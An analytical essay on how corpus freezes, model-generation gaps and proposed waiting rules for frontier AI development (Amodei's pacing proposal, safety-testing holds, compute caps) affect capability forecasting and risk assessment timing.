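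A move to a much larger base model causes the opposite problem, because the developer's recent results come from models that differ too much from the new one. When The Decoder published *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building "much larger base models"*, Google's most recent release was Gemini 3.6 Flash, a model built for speed and low cost. Even recent test results for a Flash model are a weak basis for predicting the capabilities of a model from Google's largest pretraining run.

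An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the index rises 2.5 points a month, half from growing compute and half from better methods, and compute normally grows tenfold in 18 months. Over nine months, a straight-line forecast gives a gain of 22.5 points. But if the new base uses ten times the compute of the last tested model, the developer gets 18 months of compute growth at once, which adds 22.5 points, and better methods add another 11.25. The total gain is 33.75 points, 50% more than forecast. A planner who expects such a jump should base the forecast on compute as well as elapsed time, and should test at least one pilot close to the new size.

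### Rules that space generations out

If overlap leaves developers choosing data on old evidence, a rule could require them to wait. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a waiting period in November 2026, but for a different reason. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation based on five principles, including a speed limit on AI systems improving their own successors. According to the passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a company could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. A government agency could extend the period substantially.

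Anthropic is trying a shorter version on its own. Amodei commits the company to waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, according to his essay as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

Under this rule, test results would still mostly arrive after the next freeze. The rule restricts what a new model may be used for, so a company could still freeze a corpus and start pretraining during the wait, as long as it used older models for the work. With freezes every three months and a seven-month gap, the company would already have frozen two later corpora before the wait began.

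If the wait is long enough, results would arrive before the new model starts helping with research. Testing continues for about 25 days after training ends on the middle estimates, and for 42 days on the high ones. A 60-day wait would be long enough in either case, but 14 days would be too short.

Waiting could also help a planner indirectly by slowing the trend. If the wait cut progress on the invented index by a tenth, from 2.5 to 2.25 points a month, the chance of crossing at a nine-month horizon would fall from 37% to 26%. Real estimates of the slowdown vary with the milestone. In Lifland's model, a 60–90 day wait delays full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence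 by about four months and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. They explain that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

Lifland also estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since Amodei is describing a setback for the company and Lifland an effect on the world. Neither figure measures whether Anthropic will know more when it freezes the corpus.

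To affect the freeze, a rule would have to apply to training. Suppose a company could not freeze its next corpus until 60 to 90 days after it finished training the current model. With a seven-month gap, training ends about 6.2 months after the freeze, so freezes would come every 8.2 to 9.2 months. The forecast horizon would be the same length, hardly better than the nine months that result from freezing a corpus every three months. The main benefit is that the company would not yet have frozen the next corpus when results arrived, so it could correct a bad data mix before repeating it.

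In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), the LessWrong user annawang suggests that developers file a hash, a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights, with an auditor. For a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90, they could use the checkpoint only for safety testing, though they could keep training it. According to annawang, if the wait also blocked the next checkpoint's training, developers would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and better methods would pile up unused during the delay and then arrive all at once.

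The second objection is serious for anyone forecasting capabilities, because a model that uses nine months of improvements differs more from its predecessor than one that uses three. A spacing rule would therefore work best if the company could keep doing small pilot runs between full models, which would make the next full model easier to predict.

Other proposals also target how models are used rather than when data is frozen. Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models for their own research. He estimates that Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones by an average of about 5 points on the company's index between February and September 2026, or about four months of progress at the long-run rate of 1.2 points a month. Under this rule, the final assessment would come before research use, but companies might be tempted to rush it. In *Comparing AI R&D compute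 caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare such waiting rules with a cap on the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. They find the cap about as good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A cap could slow the trend, but it wouldn't put the results in any particular order either.

Critics who want a much larger slowdown think the waits are too short to matter. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach dangerous capability levels after self-improvement takes off, in which case 14-day waits would add only 84 days. Lifland argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an agreement with China. Amodei opposes stopping altogether, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The same worry applies to any rule that spaces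 out American freezes but not Chinese ones.

The waiting rule also depends on the measurements it is meant to make time for. Someone has to test a model to decide whether it has "significantly greater capabilities", and several standard tests are already too easy to distinguish the strongest models. annawang proposes penalising developers who wrongly claim that a model isn't covered, which would give them a reason to test early but wouldn't improve the tests.

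Amodei's separate proposal on risk assessments sets the deadline closest to the corpus freeze. Companies would have to complete an assessment of alignment, monitoring and security each time they start training a new frontier model. Lawmakers could also require the assessment to include a forecast of dangerous capabilities, along with the date and results of the last model tested. The company would then have to state in writing how far ahead it is forecasting. If the assessment were due before the freeze rather than just before pretraining starts, the company could still change the data.
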